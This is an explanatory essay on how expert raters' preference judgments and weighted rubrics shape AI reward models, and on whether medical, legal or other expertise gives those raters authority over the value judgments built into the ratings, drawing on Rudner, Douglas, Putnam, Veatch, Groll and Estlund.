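# Whether domain expertise gives raters authority over value judgments in AI preference data

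## How experts came to judge AI answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing. A model with only that training will continue a text fluently, but it will also repeat false, abusive or dangerous material from that writing. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people called raters, or annotators, judge the model's answers. A rater's verdict that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is good or bad on some scale, is called a preference judgment.

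Most early raters had no special training in the subjects they rated. Developers now increasingly hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and others with domain expertise, meaning superior knowledge and skill in a field, usually certified by a credential. A doctor can tell whether a dose is correct, but whether one answer is better than another often also depends on value judgments about what matters and how much, such as how to weigh reassurance against caution. People who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about these judgments. It is not obvious that knowing more about a field gives anyone the right to make them on behalf of the patients, clients and users who bear the consequences.

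### From a doctor's choice to a trained model

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbot answers. She draws her questions from cases she has seen. In a typical one, a parent asks whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor.

Suppose a model gives two answers to that parent. Answer A tells the parent to take the child to a clinic today. Answer B explains how to care for the child at home and lists the signs that call for a doctor. The doctor reads both and picks B.

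*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. Raters rank the chatbot's answers. If several raters have ranked the same answer, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

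The link between choices and scores is usually a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. It never reaches 100%, which allows for a rater who sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer.

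Nobody observes the scores, so the developer fits the reward model by looking for scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. When the doctor picks B, the fitting raises B's score relative to A's. A single choice has little effect, but the reward model learns a pattern from thousands of them and applies it to answers no doctor has read. During training, the chatbot writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices.

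The formula doesn't record the doctor's reason. She may have picked B because A overstated the danger, or because she dislikes sending worried parents to crowded clinics, but the reward model receives the same signal either way. Raters can add an explanation, but few do. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models and pick the better answer. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences, only 153 of them with a reason. The researchers used the preferences to rank twelve models with the same formula.

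### Points instead of choices

In another approach, experts write a rubric in advance, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Each criterion usually carries points, called its weight, that determine how much it counts relative to the others.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, is the clearest large example. For it, 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. A grader had to be able to mark each criterion true or false. The experts chose a level of importance for each criterion, then a number of points between −10 and +10. Eight points or more meant that an answer failed without the element, one to three points meant it was a nice extra, and −8 or below meant an error that made the answer invalid, harmful or unethical. One criterion took points off any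 answer that discussed section 355 of the US tax code, which was irrelevant to the question. A language model then graded the answers, and the better model graders agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

PRBench is a test, but the same points can serve as a reward in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the points for every desired feature the answer has and every fault it avoids, then dividing by the total points in the rubric, ignoring minus signs. Whoever sets the points therefore decides how much each consideration counts. An invented rubric for the feverish child might give 9 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care, 5 for asking the child's age, 2 for plain language and −8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children with viral infections. An answer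 that names the signs in plain language but doesn't ask the child's age or recommend aspirin earns 19 of 24, or 0.79. If it also recommends aspirin, it earns 11 of 24, or 0.46.

That person need not be the expert. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical questions using rubrics that were mostly written by a language model from reference answers. The language model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and in one version of the method the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively). They also compared sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI built with physicians. Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Model-written rubrics did about as well, at 35.9%, when the model writing them could see a reference answer, and worse, at 32.0%, when it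 could not. In that experiment, good human answers seem to have helped more than human-written criteria.

Rubrics also let a developer use a small number of expert judgments to score many outputs. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard asked specialists to grade roughly 100 search queries that a model had rewritten, and to explain the grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. A language model then applied those criteria, as one part of the reward, to more than 600,000 attempts by another model, which trained on about 79,000 questions with eight attempts at each.

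In medicine, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two routes. Its rubrics cover basic proficiency, extra merits such as empathy, and safety, and a safety violation outranks everything else. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics under instructions from experts, and medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500. The researchers fitted a reward model to criterion-by-criterion comparisons, then used it to train a small open model, which gained 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance. Physicians judged the test answers, but they used rubrics produced by the same process as the training data. The gains are therefore good evidence that the model learned the standard in the rubrics, but much weaker evidence that the standard was right.

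Developers have reasons to use both rubrics and direct comparisons. A rubric shows where an answer lost points, and a machine can apply it repeatedly. A direct comparison can capture qualities that an expert recognises but would struggle to list. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both methods to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had deliberately produced the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150) and took less than half the time.

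### From crowd workers to specialists

The work of judging answers moved to specialists as chatbots improved, because an untrained reader can no longer see what is wrong with answers that are fluent and mostly correct. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on this work, describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers. One mathematician in the report devises problems that he expects to stump every model for two years, but ChatGPT gives him the answer in half an hour.

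Intermediary companies supply the experts. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold reported in February 2026 that Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day in total, with software engineers most in demand, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Later that year, Dagens PS put the figure at over $4 million.

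Crowd work has not disappeared. In October 2026 PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, put experts at 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so most people there are still something else. The gap in pay is wide, as the figures above and those in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* make plain:

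| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple labelling tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Generalists checking AI search output | $50 | CBS News |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Specialists in psychiatry | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

Most of these numbers come from recruiters' own advertisements, and some workers earn much less than an advertisement promised.

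The requirements for experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) are at the upper end of what laboratories ask of professionals. *GDPval* tests models on real office work from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experts needed at least four years in their occupation, and those hired had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and takes a professional about seven hours.

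For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation then ranked work by models and by humans without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models' work had recognisable features. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time.

GDPval let experts judge more than correctness. They often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, which the researchers present as a strength of the test. These criteria affected the outcome. In autumn 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as the human version or better. It stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the example shows how many qualities besides correctness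 can influence a professional's judgment that one piece of work is better than another.

### What an expert adds

Developers have at least three reasons to pay experts to judge AI answers, and these reasons are easy to confuse because one expert often satisfies all of them.

Experts catch factual errors. Mike Prokop, an anesthesiologist who has worked with Mercor, told CBS News that he and his colleagues teach models to reason so that they stop presenting falsehoods as facts. Few lay raters could have caught the error that one clinician found on MedArena. The clinician recognised a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, in an image of brain tissue, and saw that one of the two models had described a structure that was not there.

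Experts also know their profession's standards, which cover more than factual accuracy. PRBench's legal rubrics have separate categories for procedural correctness and for disclosing risks and ethical problems. Chiao steps in when an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or "not quite safe". An answer can be alarmist without containing a false sentence. Calling it alarmist means judging how much worry the facts justify, and medical training teaches a view on that along with the facts.

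Experts' backgrounds also lend credibility. Scale AI's *Expert AI Training Data*, a sales page, advertises alumni of every Ivy League university and names Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and other financial firms. The GDPval paper lists more than fifty past employers of its experts, including the US Department of Justice and Kmart. A career at a demanding firm is some evidence of skill, but these lists also reassure customers and readers who will never see the ratings.

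Catching errors is the easiest of these to defend, but it may account for only a modest share of what expert raters do. Among the licensed clinicians who asked medical questions on MedArena and explained their choice, about a third cited depth and detail, and only about a fifth cited accuracy and clinical validity. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small and a language model sorted the reasons into categories, but much of what decided the clinicians' preferences was something other than accuracy.

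Mercor faced a clearer case of this problem when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier. They wrote jokes and rubrics, but the company found that people differ in what they find funny. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the solution was to use experts who understand humour in different places. More experts would help a model learn what different audiences laugh at, but the developer would still have to decide whose sense of humour the model should have.

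Coyne observes that developers rarely say what role they give their raters. A rater may stand in for the developer, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise an authority to decide. A doctor who picks answer B for the parent of a feverish child could be doing any of these. She can spot errors, she knows how her profession handles such cases, and her name makes the product easier to trust. Which of these, if any, entitles her to decide what matters?

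## How facts and values mix in a single rating

When a doctor prefers the AI answer that advises keeping a feverish child at home, her choice depends partly on facts, such as how often a fever like this turns out to be serious. It also depends on a value judgment about how much it matters to spare a family a needless trip, compared with catching a rare illness early.

A judgment is value-laden if two people could agree on every relevant fact, including how likely each outcome is, reason without error, and still reach different verdicts. They might care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees. "This answer is better" is usually a value-laden judgment. "This tablet contains 500 milligrams of paracetamol" is not, because anyone who disputes it has a fact wrong. Calling a judgment value-laden doesn't imply that it is arbitrary or that every set of values is as good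 as any other.

### Weights

The sum that turns a rubric's points into a score can also serve as a rough model of any rater's overall judgment:

Q(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

Here Q(x) is the overall quality of answer x. Each s is how well the answer meets one criterion, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and each w is that criterion's weight. A doctor who picks the better of two answers may never think in numbers, but if her choices are consistent, a set of weights can often summarise them.

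Suppose an elderly man with severe heart failure asks a chatbot about a new pain in his chest and mentions that he has decided against further hospital stays. Answer A urges him to call an ambulance and ignores his decision. Answer B respects his decision and suggests ways to stay comfortable, but doesn't urge emergency care. Two doctors agree completely about how well each answer meets each criterion. The first assigns a weight of 8 to urging emergency care and 4 to respecting the patient's wishes. The second reverses the weights.

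| | Urges emergency care | Respects his wishes | First doctor's total | Second doctor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The first doctor prefers A and the second prefers B. Neither has made a medical mistake that the other could correct.

Their votes are then used to train a reward model. If a developer hires equal numbers of doctors with each set of weights, the votes split evenly and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two answers equal scores, so the chatbot is trained as if they were equally good, which none of the doctors believes. If seven in ten of the doctors share the first doctor's weights, answer A scores about 0.85 points higher. By choosing whom to hire, the developer has decided how much a patient's wishes count against urgency, perhaps without realizing it.

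Many comparisons don't depend on the weights. An answer that urged the man to call an ambulance, but also acknowledged his decision and explained that he could still refuse treatment, might fully meet both criteria. Each doctor would then give it 12 points, and it would beat both A and B under any positive weights. The doctors' agreement wouldn't show how they trade one criterion against the other.

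A weighted sum also lets enough success on one criterion make up for failure on another, which some raters reject. The ProMedical rubrics described earlier let a safety violation override everything else, so no amount of empathy can compensate for one. Making safety override other criteria is also a value choice, and a stronger one than giving it a large weight.

### Thresholds

Criteria that look purely factual can still require a value judgment. A rubric might include "recommends emergency care if the child needs it", which a grader marks true or false. Nobody reading a parent's short message can be certain what the child needs, so the grader has to decide how likely an emergency must be before the answer should recommend emergency care.

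Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

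The feverish child gives a simple numerical version. Let p be the probability of an emergency. Sending a child who doesn't need it has a cost C, which covers the journey, the hours of waiting and the worry. Keeping home a child who does need it causes a loss L, the extra harm from missing an emergency that a hospital would have caught. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected losses are:

- send the child: (1 − p)C
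- keep the child at home: pL

Sending is better when (1 − p)C is less than pL. Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), and therefore:

send to emergency care if p > C / (C + L)

This is a special case of the standard rule for choosing between two acts, which *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) sets out in a footnote. The rule requires knowing how much better or worse one act is than the other in each possible situation. Only the ratio of those differences matters, so we don't need a precise value for every outcome.

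Suppose two doctors agree that p is 0.2. One thinks a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless visit (L = 9C), so her threshold is 0.1 and she would send the child. The other thinks it is three times as bad (L = 3C), so his threshold is 0.25 and he would not. At this probability, a doctor would send the child if they thought a missed emergency was more than four times as bad as a needless visit.

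How many needless visits are worth one early diagnosis depends partly on facts. A doctor knows better than most people what untreated meningitis does to a child, but she probably knows less about what a lost day's pay would mean to this parent. Neither piece of knowledge determines how many visits to accept.

Rudner wrote about the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem much earlier, when scientists classify their data. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and got different tumour counts. The third time, seven pathologists used a new classification system meant to make the categories clearer, but they still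 could not readily agree and classified the slides by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may set limits that are too weak. Calling every borderline growth cancerous will protect the public better but may lead to unnecessary rules for industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

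The case doesn't prove that values caused the disagreement, since the seven may have seen the tissue differently. Douglas argues that when a slide leaves the question open, a pathologist should consider which error would be worse. A rater who has to mark a borderline answer as safe or unsafe is in the same position. Douglas also holds that values can affect how much evidence a person demands but can't replace evidence. For example, a doctor who dislikes crowded clinics shouldn't conclude from her dislike that the child is well.

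Differences in thresholds may help explain why doctors disagree about AI answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. HealthBench's creators list "risk tolerance" and "perceived severity" among the causes of disagreement, along with ambiguous criteria and conversations, but these percentages don't show how much each cause contributes.

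### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Instructions to raters often use words such as "harmful", "safe" and "helpful". Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick, because they both describe and evaluate. "Good" and "right" are thin, because they convey little about what a thing is like. *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (Putnam, 2002) gives the example of a cruel teacher. Anyone who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised him without needing to add that he is not a good man. Yet a historian can use "cruel" to describe a king whose conduct provoked a rebellion.

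Thick concepts find their way into science through what Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls mixed claims. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

- It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
- The definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential values concern what is good for a person.)

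The claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being mixes facts and values. Researchers can measure commutes and survey commuters, but they also have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. That choice can change the result. Alexandrova points to a study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

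"Answer B is more likely to harm the patient" has the same structure. For the man with heart failure, two doctors could agree that answer B makes an earlier death at home more likely and answer A makes another hospital stay more likely. They could still disagree about which answer is more harmful, because one sees an unwanted hospital stay as a serious harm and the other sees it as an inconvenience on the way to treatment. Evaluative wording is common in medical rubrics. When Borgohain and Mariathas had language models sort HealthBench criteria, the models classified most of them as normative rather than factual or procedural.

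Certainty about the facts would make disputes about thresholds irrelevant, but it would not settle disputes about what counts as harm. If the doctors knew for certain whether the feverish child had an emergency, their different thresholds would no longer matter. If they knew for certain what would happen to the man with heart failure, they would still have to decide whether an unwanted hospital stay is a harm. Alexandrova notes that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if scientists removed every moral consideration from decisions about how much evidence to require.

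She identifies two dangers in using such claims. In "imposition", researchers adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. In "inattention", they don't notice that they have made a value judgment. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant she knows that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. A doctor who takes "safe" to mean "least likely to end in death" could make the same mistake, and a patient who fears a long decline more than death might object to that definition.

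### Whether facts and values can be separated

All of this assumes that we can tell the factual part of a judgment from the evaluative part. Putnam gave two reasons for denying that this is always possible.

Putnam argued that science itself depends on values. Scientists choose between theories partly by judging which is simpler or more coherent, and those are judgments about how people ought to reason. This is a good objection to the view that facts are free of all values. It matters less for the two doctors, who share these standards of reasoning and disagree about something else. Putnam accepted that ethical values and the values that guide scientific reasoning serve different concerns.

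Putnam's argument about thick concepts is more troubling for anyone who wants a doctor to report only the facts. He argued that "cruel" can't be split into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and a separate attitude of disapproval, as philosophers who defend a strict division between facts and values have tried to do. The description doesn't fit. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from developing their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. "Suffering" isn't a neutral word for pain, either. Putnam argued that a person can know which new cases count as cruel only if they can see them from the evaluative point of view that gives the word its purpose.

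"Harmful" also mixes facts and values. Chemotherapy damages the body, but doctors don't usually call it harmful on balance when it is likely to save the patient. A soothing answer that leads someone to miss a treatment they would have wanted may harm them, even if they never feel worse for having read it. A developer therefore can't expect a doctor to judge whether an answer is harmful without drawing on her own values.

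However, it doesn't follow that every rating is an inseparable blend of facts and values. Putnam rejected the idea that every meaningful judgment must be one or the other, but he explicitly allowed that distinguishing them can be useful for particular purposes, and remarked that ordinary distinctions don't always apply. The doctors who weighted urgency and the patient's wishes differently readily agreed on how well each answer met each criterion. Their weights can be written down and compared without a general theory of facts and values.

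Developers can sometimes do something similar with thick words. Instead of asking whether an answer is harmful, they could ask how likely it is to lead to death within a month, and how likely it is to lead to a hospital stay the patient has refused. These questions let a doctor contribute what she knows without deciding how bad each outcome would be, though they don't define harm. *Values in science* (Peters, 2020) defends a similar approach to mixed claims. Researchers can write "if well-being is measured as life satisfaction, then happiness does not always promote it", and readers who reject that measure can see where they disagree.

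Alexandrova objects to having scientists settle the facts while someone else makes the value judgments. She argues that value judgments keep arising during research, as when an investigator has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks a strict division wastes what scientists learn about values from studying facts. For example, psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutions had done to orphans. Peters replies that whoever makes the value judgments would do it badly if they ignored such knowledge.

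Peters seems right that a division of labour doesn't have to silence experts, but his reply doesn't remove the practical difficulty. A developer who replaces "harmful" with "leads to serious complications" will soon need to know which complications are serious, and nobody can anticipate every such question. Separation works best where people can name the competing considerations in advance, as with the two weights, and worst where a single word has to cover cases nobody has foreseen. The success of any procedure for dividing the work depends on how much of the value judgment people can make explicit.

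### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey proposed a way for experts to avoid the thresholds. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, so he concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do.

Richard Jeffrey used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same evidence might justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child, because a mistake would be much worse for the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both the vet and the physician. If she gives them the probability, each can apply a different threshold. In the same way, a doctor could tell a parent that the chance of an emergency is about 20%, and the parent could decide whether that is high enough to justify a trip to the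 emergency room.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%, and so has still made a value judgment, only at an earlier step. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that physics textbooks print laws without attaching probabilities to them. Douglas's rat liver example raises another problem, because a probability may rest on data already classified by someone more concerned with avoiding one kind of error than the other.

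Even so, a probability usually leaves more of the decision open than a verdict does. Suppose the doctor can say only that the chance of an emergency is between 15% and 30%. A parent who would go to hospital for any chance above 10% should go. A parent whose threshold is 25% knows that the decision is close and that more information would help. Neither parent would learn as much if the doctor just said "stay at home".

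A chatbot could follow Jeffrey's advice by explaining the odds and leaving the choice to the parent. But a doctor comparing that answer with a plain instruction to stay at home must still make a value judgment, weighing the parent's freedom to decide against the risk of confusing someone who is frightened and short of time.

Jeffrey's solution also requires a form that lets the doctor report a probability. If the only options are "A is better" and "B is better", she has to apply her own threshold. The philosopher Katie Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion along these lines in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and argues that there are deep-seated practical reasons why scientific advisers have to make value judgments.

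An AI developer who sees only raters' verdicts also can't tell why they disagree. The two doctors who agreed on a probability of 20% but had thresholds of 10% and 25% would vote for different answers. So would two doctors who shared a threshold of 20% but estimated the probability at 30% and 10%. The developer sees one vote for each answer in both cases, although better evidence about fevers might resolve the second disagreement but not the first.

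## The argument from expertise to authority

When a developer hires doctors to judge medical answers, the doctors' thresholds and weights help determine what the chatbot tells everyone else. The case for letting them do so can seem too obvious to spell out. It has roughly this form:

1. Experts know more of the relevant facts than other people.
2. Whoever knows more of the relevant facts judges better what to do.
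3. The better judge's verdict should settle the matter.
4. So the expert's verdict should settle the matter.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the argument starts with one kind of authority and ends with another. A person has theoretical authority when their judgment gives others reason to believe something, and practical authority when their decision gives others reason to act on it, even if they think the decision is wrong. A meteorologist has theoretical authority about tomorrow's rain, but she can't call off a football match. The referee has the practical authority to do that, and if he calls off the match, the players should leave the pitch even if they think it is fit to play on.

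A developer who trains a chatbot on a doctor's ratings, without asking whose values they should reflect, treats those ratings as settling questions of value, even though the doctor gives no one orders. To justify this, the developer needs more than a reason to trust her on the facts.

### What experts know

The first premise is often true, since an emergency doctor knows far more about fevers than almost any parent. It can still fail in two ways.

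A good reputation may not reflect superior knowledge. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. The finding concerns differences among experts, so it doesn't imply that lay people would have done just as well. But developers who choose raters by their professional standing may not get the most knowledgeable experts.

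A question may also extend beyond the expert's field. In *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), the philosopher Iskra Fileva discusses epidemiologists' advice to lock down during the Covid-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists know how infections spread, but a lockdown also costs people their jobs and can leave those who live alone seriously depressed. Someone who takes an epidemiologist's word on whether to lock down is relying on partial expertise.

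American courts have faced this problem because a jury may give too much weight to a witness with impressive credentials. The Supreme Court of Michigan has held that a witness "must be an expert in the precise problem" on which they give an opinion. Spielman and Agich (1999), in *The Future of Bioethics Testimony*, describe how hard this standard is to apply when a question is partly medical and partly ethical. In *Wetherill v. University of Chicago*, a federal court let an ethics professor testify about informed consent in medical research although he had no medical training. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee dispute over frozen embryos, critics complained that a geneticist who testified lacked expertise in ethics.

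A single preference judgment about a medical answer can raise both problems, and no judge limits the rater to the part she is qualified to assess.

### From knowing more to judging better

In his 1973 article "Generalization of Expertise", the medical ethicist Robert Veatch named the common mistake of assuming that skill in a field carries over to the value choices people make within it.

Veatch later developed the point into a dilemma for doctors who claim to know what is best for a patient. If a doctor considers only the patient's medical well-being, she leaves out much of what the patient cares about, and few rational people want the best possible health no matter what they must give up for it. If she considers the patient's well-being as a whole, she has to judge financial, legal, aesthetic and spiritual matters, in which she has no training.

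Veatch also did not think that doctors could avoid value judgments by keeping to strictly medical goods. Preserving life, curing disease, relieving suffering and promoting health can conflict, and medical training provides no definite method for balancing them. He even suggested that doctors might tend to balance them in unusual ways.

Fileva gives the example of an oncologist who recommends chemotherapy to Ana, a cancer patient. The treatment would reduce the chance of her cancer returning by 10 percent, but it would make her ill enough to miss several months of work and set back her career. The same treatment might be a good choice for Sam, who is 75, retired and already bald. The oncologist knows the risks and benefits better than either patient. But how to weigh them depends on what each patient values, and Fileva argues that this would remain true even if every oncologist recommended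 the treatment.

Someone who knows more can even give worse advice. Suppose an adult with a fever would want to go to hospital only if the chance of an emergency were above 25%. Her doctor knows that the chance is exactly 20%, but his own threshold is 10%, so he tells her to go. Her neighbour shares her threshold but wrongly guesses that the chance is 10%, and tells her to stay at home. By the patient's own values, the neighbour's advice is right, because the actual chance is below 25%.

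The premise is much more plausible if the judges have the same values. In that case, better information will usually lead to a better choice.

#### Values that belong to a field

One defence of the second premise is that some values are part of the expertise itself, and Fileva accepts that this is sometimes true. A physicist should prefer a clumsy theory with strong evidence to an elegant one with weak evidence, and anyone who disagrees has misunderstood physics. Members of a literary prize committee may weigh originality against flawless execution differently, but each is still giving an expert opinion, because weighing those qualities is part of judging novels.

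The bioethicist John Arras describes two opposed camps on whether medicine has values of its own in this sense. One holds that doctors can get all the moral guidance they need from a morality internal to medicine. The other, which includes Veatch, holds that no such morality exists and that the norms must come from outside medicine.

Even if the first camp is right, its view may not help much with the ratings that cause trouble. Commitments to preserving life and to relieving suffering could be part of being a doctor. But the two doctors who disagreed about the man with heart failure could share both commitments and still weigh them differently.

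#### What a doctor can know about a patient's good

The philosopher Daniel Groll thinks Veatch was too sceptical. In *What Health Care Providers Know* (2011), he accepts that every treatment decision involves values but argues that doctors can often know what is best for a patient anyway.

His main case is Horace Johnson, a 40-year-old man with diabetes and gangrene in his little toe. Dr. Garcia believes that he could die unless a surgeon amputates it. Mr. Johnson refuses. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent, so nobody may operate against his will. Groll asks whether Dr. Garcia nevertheless knows better than he does, and argues that it depends on why he refuses:

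| Mr. Johnson's reason | What they disagree about | Can medicine settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amputation won't work, and he will recover without it | How to cure him | Yes, from studies and knowledge of the body |
| God generally cures people with this kind of gangrene | How to cure him | Yes, by checking whether such people recover |
| God will cure him in particular | How to cure him | No, or not until it is too late |
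| He would rather die with ten toes than live with nine | What to aim for | No |

Many disputes in medicine are like the one in the top row. Once a patient has settled on a goal, such as playing the trumpet again, a doctor can often say with confidence how to reach it. The decision still rests on a value judgment, but doctor and patient agree on it.

No study could show that a long life with nine toes is better than a short one with ten. But Groll argues that this doesn't have to leave Dr. Garcia unsure. Most people would say they know that dying to keep a little toe is a bad decision, and she can know it too without special expertise on the question. She should feel free to argue with Mr. Johnson, or to ask his family or his priest to talk to him, as long as she doesn't present her opinion as a medical finding.

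This is a good reply to Veatch, but it gives little support to the argument from expertise. Dr. Garcia knows the value of a toe because she is a sensible person, and a bus driver could know it equally well. Fileva makes a similar point about a man who refuses a nearly painless, life-saving injection with no side effects. He is being unreasonable because it isn't sane to rank a pinprick as worse than death, and a doctor's endorsement adds nothing to that judgment. A developer doesn't need a doctor to make value judgments this obvious, and medical training gives the doctor no clear advantage on those where reasonable people disagree.

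Groll also warns that a disagreement about goals can look like a disagreement about how to reach them. He imagines a patient who wants a surgeon to remove her healthy leg because she feels it isn't part of her. She and her doctor both say they want her to be as healthy as possible, but they mean different things by "healthy". Raters who all want a "safe" answer may also mean different things by "safe".

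### From judging better to having the right to decide

The third premise is that if an expert judges both facts and values better than the people around her, her verdict should settle the matter. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

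Medicine seems to be a counterexample. Plato's comparison between politics and medicine is persuasive because nobody would hold a vote on a life-or-death operation. Estlund answers that a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The surgeon's skill gives the patient a good reason to consent, but it doesn't give the surgeon the right to operate on someone who has refused.

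An argument from expertise to authority needs a further principle connecting the two. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If that were true, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism is correct. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong, and that the same reasoning is no better when applied to economists.

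The philosopher Daniel Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that we can respect experts without obeying them, for example by listening carefully to them or giving them awards. This is an objection to another possible principle, that experts deserve obedience.

#### Acceptability to all qualified points of view

Estlund proposes that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He excludes crazy and vicious ones, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another, but includes many that are merely mistaken. An atheist may be wrong about God and still have a qualified objection to laws that rest on the pope's knowledge of God's will.

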